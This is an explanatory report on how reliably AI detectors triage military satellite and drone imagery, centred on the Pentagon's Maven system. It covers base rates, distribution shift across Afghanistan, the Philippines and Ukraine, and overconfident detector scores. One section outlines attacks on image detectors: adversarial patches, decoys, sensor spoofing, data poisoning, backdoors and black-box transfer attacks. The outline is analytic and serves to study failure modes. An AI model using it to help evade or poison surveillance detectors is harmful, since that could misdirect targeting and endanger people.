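# Reliability of AI triage for satellite, drone and sensor intelligence in adversarial settings

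## What AI triage of surveillance data is and how it can fail

AI triage is the use of machine learning to sort the data that satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers collect, and to flag the small part that a human analyst should examine. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to look for vehicles, ships, aircraft and missile launchers across areas too large for people to watch. The data includes photographs, video, infrared imagery and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from many echoes received along the sensor's path and works at night and through cloud. It also includes Automatic Identification System (AIS) messages, in which ships report their own identity and position by radio.

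The argument for AI triage is that satellites, drones and other sensors collect more data than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the company's satellites, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would take about 31,000 full-time analysts. The US military's own drones and satellites collect far more. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage.

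Even so, people still do most of the scanning. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that interprets imagery, writes that analysts continue to scan images and identify objects by hand. She wants a machine to make the first pass by default, with manual scanning as an exception that must be justified. Under that default, no person would look at the images the machine passes over.

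### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose a satellite photographs countryside where an opponent may be keeping mobile missile launchers. The picture is enormous, so software cuts it into small squares, called tiles, and feeds them to a detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds and names the object's class. The detector's developers trained it on labelled pictures rather than giving it a written description of a launcher, adjusting its internal numbers until its boxes and names matched the labels.

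The detector might draw a box on one image tile, label it "launcher" and give it a confidence score of 0.83. Boxes that score above a cut-off chosen by the operators, perhaps 0.5, go into an analyst's queue, usually with the highest scores first. Everything else goes into storage. The analyst opens the tile, compares it with earlier images or other sensors, and confirms or rejects the label. Someone then decides how to respond, for example by sending a drone for a closer look, writing a report or ordering a strike.

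The score and the cut-off are both easy to misread. A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance of being right only if the detector is well calibrated, so that about 83% of the flags with that score prove correct. Pierson notes that there is little doctrine on how analysts should handle confidence scores. Setting the cut-off means choosing which errors to accept, because a lower one lets through more real launchers but also more false flags. No cut-off can separate a launcher from a hay barn if the detector gives them the same score.

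### The Maven Smart System and the detectors behind it

The best-known platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, but the name "Maven" covers several things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Its detectors are called Maven ATR, for automated target recognition. The Maven Smart System is the software, built mainly by the data company Palantir, that gathers the detectors' output and many other feeds on a shared map. CSIS, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that one regional command's version had 179 data sources in 2024 and that the number has grown since.

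A potential target appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The user can validate the label, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program.

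Detections can also reach the platform from outside. The NGA buys some of its detections from companies. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which Maxar finds aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at sites around the world and delivers the results within hours of collection. The contract is part of a purchasing programme named Luno, and the agency's commercial chief said that 85 to 90% of Luno awards so far use some form of AI (*Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*, Defense Daily). Palantir has shown the Maven platform taking in another firm's detections and passing them to language-model assistants, which answer questions about them in plain English. A detector's error can therefore carry over into a map and then into a written summary, and a well-designed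 interface does not correct it.

The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said that the system helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the US war against Iran, which took place between those dates. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including reserves, in October. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. The Pentagon has also ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with its own protected budget line, and has moved oversight of it from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is now the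 Super Intelligence Office, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America in November.

Some people with Maven accounts use it for work other than reviewing detections. Marines file routine situation reports through a Maven application, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among the newer uses. The title of Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, is a fair description. A count of targets struck also doesn't show how many of them were correctly labelled. The strongest published evidence for the platform concerns labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had drawn on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its supporting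 evidence covers speed and headcount, not accuracy. The few accuracy figures that exist for Maven's detectors vary a great deal with the terrain.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Three quantities determine what ends up in the analyst's queue. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flags that are real targets. The base rate is how common real targets are in the data searched, and it is usually very low in military searches.

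Take a million tiles, of which 100 hold a launcher, so that the base rate is one in 10,000. Let the detector have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one empty tile in a thousand. It finds 90 launchers. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 empty tiles. The queue therefore holds about 1,090 flags, and only 8% of them are launchers. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

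Triage is useful here even with a precision of 8%. At ten seconds a tile, a person would need nearly 2,800 hours to review all one million tiles, but only about three hours to review the queue, which still contains nine out of ten launchers.

If conditions change, the same detector might catch only 30% of the launchers, and its false-alarm rate might also rise tenfold.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Flags in the queue | Precision |
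|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | about 1,090 | about 8% |
| Recall falls | 30% | 0.1% | 30 | 70 | about 1,030 | about 3% |
| False alarms rise too | 30% | 1% | 30 | 70 | about 10,030 | about 0.3% |

The middle row is the most worrying because the failure is hard to notice. The detector now misses 70 launchers instead of 10, yet the queue is only about 6% shorter, and an analyst working through it would notice little except that fewer launchers were confirmed. That could mean the detector has become weaker or that there are fewer launchers, and in a war the searching side does not know the true number. To find out, someone would have to look through the tiles the detector did not flag, where roughly one in 14,000 contains a missed launcher. The failure in the bottom row is more obvious, since analysts will notice that checking takes 28 hours instead of three.

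The base rate also makes some reported test scores nearly useless. The original detector has a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the tiles contain a launcher, but only 8% in the field. Plain accuracy, the share of all tiles that the detector sorts correctly, is even less informative. It is 99.9% in both the first and second rows, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

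### Four causes of failure

The causes that could push a detector from the top row of that table to the bottom differ in what the opponent has to touch: nothing, the object, the signal, or the training data. For the deliberate causes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a standard vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by stage (training or deployment), by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker controls and knows. The goals include an integrity violation, where the model produces the wrong output that the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown, where users can no longer get timely and reliable service from the model. The scheme covers radar and infrared images as well as photographs.

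Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as snow on the ground, a lower sun, a new camera, or a truck model that did not exist when the developers collected their images. It can happen without an adversary, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out because their subject is attacks. But adversaries can also cause it. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images risk going out of date quickly as adversaries modify equipment and change their camouflage, and that secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they would need for retraining. The problem is harder when the model must make finer distinctions. She notes that telling a tank from a truck is often enough for an analyst, while a targeting decision may depend on telling a T-72 from a T-90. She also calls the technology mature and the remaining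 problem one of adoption, which is hard to reconcile with her warning that models can quickly go out of date.

Evasion means changing an object or its image so that a trained model misses or misnames it. An attacker who can edit the image calculates how each pixel affects the model's output, changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats until the model fails, keeping the total change too small for a person to notice. An army cannot edit the pixels in someone else's satellite, so it has to alter the object itself. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a detector fail when it is placed on or near an object. The pattern has to work at different distances and angles, in different light and within the limits of the camera, so the attacker optimises it over many simulated views at once. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed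 spectacle frames and road sign recognition with black and white stickers. Object detectors are harder to fool than models that label a whole image, because the pattern must defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

Ordinary camouflage has no separate term in this vocabulary, but it fits best under evasion, because the opponent alters the object while the system is in use to make it produce a wrong output. Unlike an adversarial patch, a camouflage net is not computed, and it hides the vehicle from people too. These differences do not make it less of a threat to a detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that sent its uncertain cases to human analysts, which made it in effect a triage system. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.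 If criminals with a financial motive rely on such simple methods, an army with paint and netting may well do the same. Human review gives limited help against either camouflage or computed patches, because a successful evasion keeps the image tile out of the analyst's queue.

A decoy, a false object made to be taken for a real target, has the opposite effect and adds flags. A detector that labels an inflatable launcher "launcher" is arguably doing what it was trained to do, so the fault lies less with the model than with the assumption that an object is what it looks like. In NIST's terms, a single decoy comes closest to an integrity violation, but a great many start to look like an attack on availability, because the queue fills faster than analysts can clear it. Decoys do more harm than their number suggests. If 100 convincing decoys are placed among the million tiles, the original detector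 adds only 90 flags to its 1,090. An analyst can reject most ordinary false alarms at a glance, but if the decoys deceive people as well, the analyst confirms 180 launchers, half of them fake.

Sensor spoofing leaves the object unchanged and feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. The simplest case is a ship that broadcasts a made-up position over AIS. Even a faultless model may then plot the ship in the wrong place. Vassilev and colleagues define attacks on machine learning as exploiting the statistical nature of the model. Spoofing fits that definition awkwardly, because a false position would deceive a human plotter just as well. Retraining the model will not necessarily help, but a second sensor that the opponent does not control might.

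Data poisoning is the earliest attack. The attacker corrupts training images or labels so that the resulting model makes errors. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, and routine testing usually exposes it. Targeted poisoning causes errors only in a few chosen cases. A backdoor is even narrower, causing errors only when a chosen trigger, such as a small painted mark, appears in the image. The attacker must therefore corrupt the training data and also place the trigger in the scene.

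Poisoning requires access that few opponents have, and Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult to carry out in the real world. The cases they document involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, not satellite imagery. In all three, attackers submitted bad samples after the model's release, counting on the operators to keep updating it with new data. Pierson recommends continuous retraining for models that go stale, but retraining to correct for distribution shift also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the model. Spoofed data can enter a model the same way. Some systems that monitor industrial plants for sabotage retrain on the plant's own readings, and an intruder who falsifies those readings for long enough can get the system to accept them as normal. Suppliers are another source of risk. Maxar's contract with the NGA involves imagery from a partner's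 satellites, a second company for model validation and a third for the AI operations platform, so the buyer has to trust the security of each. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with any of them.

### What the attacker knows

The practical danger of evasion depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its structure, internal numbers and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the design but not the numbers. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. In patch experiments, a pattern computed with full access to the model therefore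 shows roughly the upper limit of the threat. The same pattern may be much less effective against a detector its makers have never seen.

Black-box attackers have two main routes. One is to query the model repeatedly and adjust the input based on its outputs, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries for image classifiers. An army trying to hide launchers from a classified detector presumably cannot submit 1,000 test images to it. The other route requires no access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, computes a pattern that fools the substitute, and uses that pattern against the target. This often works because separately trained models tend to have similar boundaries between classes. How well the pattern transfers depends partly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and partly on how complex the substitute is.

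Attackers may also move between these categories as a war goes on. A drone that carries its detector on board can crash and be captured, which could give a black-box attacker something close to white-box access. Even an opponent with no access to any model can see which of its vehicles get hit and which survive under a new coat of paint. This is a slow and noisy way to query a detector, and the opponent loses vehicles in the process, but it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

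## Project Maven's detectors in desert, jungle and snow

Project Maven's detectors lost much of their accuracy when the US military took them from Afghanistan to the Philippines, and did badly again when it applied them to Ukraine. The cause was distribution shift: the ground was green instead of yellow, or snow covered it, or the tanks had lost their turrets. There is no sign that an opponent had tried to fool the detectors.

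Most of the public record comes from the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. There are few other sources. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) points out that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified.

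### Somalia and Afghanistan

The demonstration that launched Project Maven cost $120,000. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, paid a start-up to train a model on unclassified drone video so that it put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in real use by the end of the year. The team met the deadline by sending detectors to special operators in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them.

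Part of the trouble was that the detectors treated each video frame as a separate picture, so they could find a man in one frame and lose him in the next. At 30 frames a second, a detector that catches him in 90% of frames drops its box around him about three times a second. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Manson says that the boxes flickered and appeared around everything, and that the analysts quickly stopped using them. The Economist's review of the book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), mentions clouds that the software labelled as flying school buses.

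Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit among them and adjust how the detections appeared. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or with a coloured blob, which might cover a weapon on his shoulder. The detectors won some people over during a live raid, when one picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

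A detector with an error rate above 50% can still be useful. When flags go into a queue, a precision of 8% can save analysts thousands of hours. But the operators in Somalia were watching live video, and each false box distracted them from the picture. The same precision does more harm with live video, which probably explains why the operators unplugged a system that could occasionally detect what they had missed.

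In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. The software there initially identified trees as people and rocks as buildings, but it later improved. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. The team later ran Maven on the same video, and it detected him in less than a second. This example shows that a detector can perform well in a familiar landscape, but not how often it does, because nobody has published the number of people Maven missed.

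The 70% rate usually quoted for Afghanistan comes from The Economist's review, which does not define the "success rates" it reports. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson herself said only that the algorithms "got good enough" in desert conditions, though she did give the figure they fell to.

### Why green ground breaks a detector

That figure was 30% or lower in the Philippines. Manson explained that the objects there were different and the background was largely green. The Economist's review describes people walking in front of thick jungle, whereas the detectors had been trained on scenes with dusty yellow ground.

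Someone who can recognise a truck in the desert can usually recognise one in a forest clearing, but a detector's accuracy falls sharply because it learns to use whatever cues reduce its errors on the training images. If nearly every truck in those images is a dark shape with a hard shadow on pale sand, training gives a lot of weight to the shadow and to darkness against the ground, because both are excellent evidence of a truck. Training doesn't penalise the detector for relying on the sand, because the sand is always there.

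A toy detector with three cues, each measured from 0 to 1, is enough to reproduce the failure:

score = 0.5 × contrast with the ground + 0.2 × shadow + 0.3 × vehicle shape

| Object | Contrast | Shadow | Shape | Score | Flagged at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on sand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | yes |
| Boulder on sand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | yes |
| Truck under trees | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | no |
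| Truck under snow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | no |

These numbers are invented, and a real detector has millions of weights attached to cues that nobody has named. But the toy example shows how reliance on contrast produces both kinds of error. It makes the detector flag the boulder, much as Maven's software in Afghanistan flagged rocks, and miss the truck under the trees. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would catch both hidden trucks, but the detector would then also flag every dark object with a shadow.

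Season and viewing angle affect a detector in the same way terrain does. A drone filming a truck from the side records its wheels and doors, while a satellite almost overhead records a small rectangle. Maven started with drone video and began training models on satellite photographs only in 2020, so its satellite detectors were much newer than the programme itself.

Retraining on jungle images would help the toy detector, because contrast would no longer reliably predict trucks and training would shift weight towards shape. The improved detector might also do better elsewhere, but this is not guaranteed, because the new images only train it to ignore the changes they contain. By Manson's account, everything Maven's developers had trained in the desert or in the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine.

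### Tanks, snow and missing turrets

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US military's European command set up a targeting cell with help from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's detectors could not recognise tanks, and they could not recognise objects in snow. According to The Wire China, Manson puts the detection scores at 10 to 30%.

The detectors also failed to tell an intact tank from one whose turret an explosion had blown off. Labeling a burnt-out hull "tank" is correct in a narrow sense, but an officer choosing the next target needs to know whether the tank can still fight. The military therefore could not use Maven for battle damage assessment, the job of judging whether a strike has worked. Errors in that job can waste a missile on a wreck or leave a working tank on the road. Maven was developed during wars against insurgents, who had few tanks, so its training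 images presumably contained few wrecked ones.

To fix the detectors, the Americans redirected satellites to collect images of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They sent the images to the companies that supplied the algorithms, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and asked for better versions. The detectors' scores then started to rise.

Interviews differ on how long the recovery took. Bateman and Manson (2026) say in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* that the companies retrained the algorithms "overnight", but Manson told The Wire China that it "took time". Both can be true if a single training run took a night and the collecting, labelling and repeated attempts took weeks. Kraus's account puts a rough outer limit at May. The 18th Airborne Corps had technical difficulties at first, but by then it was regularly sending the Ukrainians possible targets, which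 it called "points of interest". It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

Russian forces withdrew from the Kyiv region around the start of April, so the column of tanks on which the detectors were trained had left before the steady flow of targets that Kraus describes began. The cell did share some finds before May, and Kraus doesn't attribute all the early difficulties to the detectors. But if the detectors were even partly to blame, Maven was at its weakest in the weeks when Kyiv was in most danger.

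It is also unclear how far the scores recovered. The next published figures appeared two years later in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), which cited Bloomberg. Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and Maven's rate was only 30% in snow. York does not say when the snow figure was measured. If it was current, accuracy in snow was still no higher than the top of the 2022 range after two more winters of war. An older measurement would not show whether the retraining had worked.

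Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was also still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to The Economist's review. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections, and an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 28 hours to reject them all.

### What retraining costs

Retraining the military's detectors for each new place is the standard remedy for distribution shift, and it helped in Ukraine. Whether it is enough depends on what retraining requires and how fast an army can supply it.

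Training an algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's review. In 2021 and 2022 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If each of those had needed its own set of images, the total would have been about 240,000. At one minute per image, labelling them would take 4,000 hours, or 100 people working a 40-hour week. The true number may well have been lower, since developers usually adjust an existing model instead of starting again. Either way, the Pentagon could manage the labour, and it could also afford the cloud computing for the support of Ukraine, which cost about $1 million a month.

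Labelling has still gone badly. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. Inconsistent labels directly harm a detector, because if half the labellers mark a covered truck and the other half skip it, the detector trains on contradictory examples. Manson says that labelling problems continue today, and that the NGA has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

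The images are harder to get than the labels. When Maven began, the team had several years of drone footage but could use none of it, because it was old, stored in cupboards and incompatible with current systems. Later, when the team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. An air force can therefore fly over a region for years and still have no usable images to train a detector for it.

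Some images don't exist until the fighting starts. Before February 2022, nobody could have photographed enough turretless Russian tanks in Ukrainian snow to train a detector. Once the war began, the Americans could photograph many Russian tanks strung out along one road, and because they were not at war themselves, nobody was attacking their satellites or data centres while the companies retrained the models. They can't count on having those conditions again. In a war that the United States was fighting from the first day, American forces would need the new detectors while they were still collecting the images to train them.

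In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days, as Bateman and Manson note. The Pentagon's total for the 38-day campaign was 13,000. A detector that needed ten days of retraining would therefore have been unfit for use while the military struck nearly half its targets. The comparison has limits, because planners choose many of the first targets before a war begins and can find a fixed building on a list without a detector. Detectors are needed for launchers and vehicles that move, because their surroundings change.

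*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), a book excerpt, reports that Cukor sent minimally tested systems into live wars because he believed there was no other way to improve them and teach troops to trust them. Distribution shift gives this view some support, because a laboratory cannot fully prepare a detector if the images that matter come only from the place of use. But fielding the detectors in Somalia and Afghanistan did not prepare them for the Philippines, and none of this experience prepared them for Ukraine. Each new theatre had its own period of failure, which put at risk the troops relying on the system and anyone near the objects it got wrong.

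### Collecting ahead of time: Chinese ships

The other way to avoid the delay is to collect the images before the war. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels and train detectors on them. The work on submarines used similar data. After some resistance from the Navy, the team obtained the patrol aircraft's data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, buoys, infrared systems, destroyers and dhows. A defence official told Manson that the United States watches the Chinese military "all the time" to get training data.

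In summer 2025 officials showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a Maven detector recognising a Chinese destroyer. Ships at sea should be easier to detect than tanks in a forest, because the background is mostly water and a destroyer is very large. A demonstration can establish little more than that the detector sometimes works. Manson told The Wire China that the effort had run into many problems and that, despite the enormous amount of data, accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be".

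The military wanted to put the detectors on small drone boats, some of which have a single camera, and sea spray on the lens could make the detector lose the ship it was tracking. More training images of destroyers won't necessarily fix this, but a second camera might. Developers had also repurposed algorithms that once looked for tanks and similar objects in satellite images, so both the viewpoint and the target were new. Other problems were organisational. The algorithms arrived late, they were hard to install on drones from many different makers, and some makers preferred their own software, which Manson understands is based on much less data.

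Images collected in peacetime also lack battle damage like that of the turretless tanks. A Chinese destroyer photographed in port is intact, but in a war it might be burning, listing or under repair. Simulated images could fill part of this gap if their makers correctly guess what the damage will look like.

Manson told Hendrix that some US officials think lower accuracy would be tolerable at sea, because a missile that misses in open water hits water rather than the civilians it would hit in a city. The argument assumes that civilian ships have had time to leave. It also leaves out American and allied ships in the same waters, which Manson warns that detectors could pick out by mistake. A detector that can see a ship but can't tell whose it is would do little to prevent that.

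### What the percentages measure

The published figures look like a series, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Theatre | Published figure | What it appears to measure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from late 2017 | more than half of detections wrong | precision, below 50% | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | "success", undefined | The Economist's review |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | "accuracy", undefined | The Wire China |
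| Ukraine, 2022 | 10–30% | "detection scores", undefined | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, published in 2024 | about 60% on tanks, 30% in snow | perhaps recall, perhaps correct naming | York |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | ten false detections per square kilometre | false alarms | The Economist's review |

In an area with 100 tanks, a detector with 30% recall finds 30 and misses 70, while a detector with 30% precision might find 90 and also raise 210 false alarms. A newspaper could fairly describe either as "30% accurate". The first has failed at triage, since most of the tanks never reach an analyst. The second gives the analyst 300 flags to check, which would take less than an hour at ten seconds each. Manson's remark that the detectors in the Philippines "couldn't recognize anything" suggests that the problem there was mostly missed objects, but this can't be confirmed from the published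 reports.

Several things also changed at once between theatres. The Afghan work relied heavily on drone video and included people among its targets. In Ukraine the Americans were looking for tanks and relied heavily on satellites. A lower score could come from the terrain, the sensor or the target, and the published figures can't separate these effects. Researchers do try to separate such effects in public work. FMoW-WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, splits satellite images by year and region so that researchers can test a model on years absent from its training data and compare its results across regions. Maven's detectors could be tested in a similar way, by changing one condition at a time and counting the misses and false alarms under each. If the Pentagon has run such tests, it has not published the method or the results. The Maven team struggled even to decide how to test an algorithm,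 partly because it had no measure of how well people did the same task.

The sources are also not independent of one another. Every figure in the table except York's comes from Manson's interviews or from a review of her book, and York was relaying Bloomberg, where Manson works. Kraus wonders whether the military sometimes gave Manson a curated view. If it did, it would likely have left out the 10% figure, so the low figures are probably roughly right. But a handful of officials recalling test scores is weak evidence for any exact number.

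York's figures from April 2024 appear to be the most recent published on the accuracy of Maven's detectors. Later claims of progress include no numbers, or numbers that measure something other than accuracy. A key member of the Maven team told Manson in about 2025 that "the machine can't be worse than a human", which is at odds with the figures Bloomberg had reported, 60% for the machine and 84% for humans. An NGA official told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding large language models had raised it to 5,000.

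This gain in speed makes accuracy more important. If 1% of targets were wrong at each stage, the number of mistakes per day would have risen from one to 50. Keeping it at one would have required an error rate 50 times lower. Shabibi (2026) says in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The rise in deaths in the title doesn't prove that the detectors got worse, since more strikes of the same accuracy would also kill more people. We would need to know how many of Maven's detections were right, and in which conditions, to tell these explanations apart.

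## An Air Force missile detector that was confident and wrong

The published figures for Maven's detectors show how often they were right, but don't cover the confidence scores that decide which flags an analyst sees first. In December 2021, a US Air Force general said a different, experimental detector was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%.

The general was Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the detector first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing it at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from nearly overhead. Its accuracy fell sharply, but its confidence worried Simpson more. He called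 the detector "confidently wrong" and said this was "not the algorithm's fault", because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. He did not think the Air Force should give up on using AI to find targets.

Nothing beyond those remarks is public. "Accurate" could mean precision, recall or correct naming, and the 90% could be an average score or a typical one. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the test can't show that the angle alone caused the poor performance. The date of the remarks is also an inference. Defense One says that Simpson spoke on a Monday, and the photograph *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21* (Scrinopskie, 2021) shows him at an intelligence technology conference on Monday 6 December.

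Later retellings have added errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the missile surface-to-air, perhaps because Defense One mentions such missiles later in its article. A Spanish summary, UNDEF's *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, presents the 90% as the detector's accuracy in good conditions. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the detector scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test.

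### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of how far a detector falls short of good calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the flags into bands by score and take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band. They then average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the flags:

ECE = Σ (flags in band ÷ all flags) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

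Suppose a detector raises 60 flags on oblique images with a confidence of 0.90, of which 54 are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.70, of which 26 are right. The first band has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. By Simpson's figures, 25 of every 100 overhead flags are right. If all of them scored 0.90, there would be only one band, and the ECE would be 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

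A detector with a low ECE can still be poor. If this one had given every overhead flag a score of 0.25, its ECE would have been zero and an analyst would have known to expect three false flags out of four, but the scores would have been useless for deciding which flag to open first. ECE also leaves out missiles the detector never flagged.

The damage to a queue is easiest to see when both kinds of image feed into it. Put the 100 oblique flags and the 100 overhead flags together and cut the queue at 0.80:

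| Flags | Score | Share right | Result of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 oblique | 0.90 | 90% | kept |
| 100 overhead | 0.90 | 25% | kept |
| 40 oblique | 0.70 | 65% | dropped |

The cut-off keeps flags that are correct 25% of the time and discards others that are correct 65% of the time. An analyst with time to check 60 flags would find 54 missiles using the oblique images alone, but only about 30 by drawing from the mixed top group. A stricter cut-off would not help, because it would still keep the unreliable flags at any value up to 0.90 and would remove every flag above that.

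### Why the score stays high

A typical detector adds up weighted evidence for "missile" into one number, z, and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 2.2, the score is 0.90. The formula has no term for how closely the picture resembles the training pictures. Suppose the detector gives most weight to a long, narrow outline, and nine out of ten such outlines in the oblique pictures were missiles. From overhead, fuel tankers and stacked pipes may have the same outline, so only one in four is a missile. The outline still produces a z of 2.2 and a score of 0.90, because the score depends only on cues in the picture. Accuracy also depends on what else in the new scenes shares those cues.

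Nobody has published how Simpson's detector works, so this is a guess about the type of failure. Public tests on satellite and aerial images show a similar one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, the parts of models that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier on top of each using undegraded pictures, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.34, while the reported calibration errors imply that average confidence was still a little under 0.7. Sensor noise did more harm than cloud, and motion blur did less, but nearly every model became overconfident.

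Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images were less well calibrated than those trained on ordinary photographs. The two groups were equal on undegraded pictures, with an ECE below 0.04, but at the third level of cloud the ECE was 0.40 for the satellite group and 0.24 for the photograph group. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' output changes too little when the picture degrades, so the classifier that uses it gets no signal that would lower its confidence score. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders, and the output of one of them, Panopticon, barely changes even though it is the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in size and design.

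Cloud also made the confidence scores less useful for identifying likely errors. On undegraded images, setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest scores made the rest more accurate. That gain shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, which is a problem for any system that sends only its doubtful cases to a person.

The encoders' calibration ranking on undegraded images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud. A buyer who picked the best-calibrated detector in a clear-weather trial would have been choosing nearly at random for cloudy conditions.

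### Rescaling the scores

The easiest remedy is to correct the detector's scores without changing the detector, using labelled images that the developers kept out of training. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides z by a single number, the temperature, chosen to make the scores best fit the results on those images. With a temperature of 2, a z of 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.75. In a yes-or-no decision, no temperature could have repaired Simpson's detector, because dividing a positive z leaves it positive and so keeps the score above 0.5, while the correct score was 0.25. A method that also subtracts a number from z could lower the score to 0.25, but only if the developers had labelled overhead images to fit it on.

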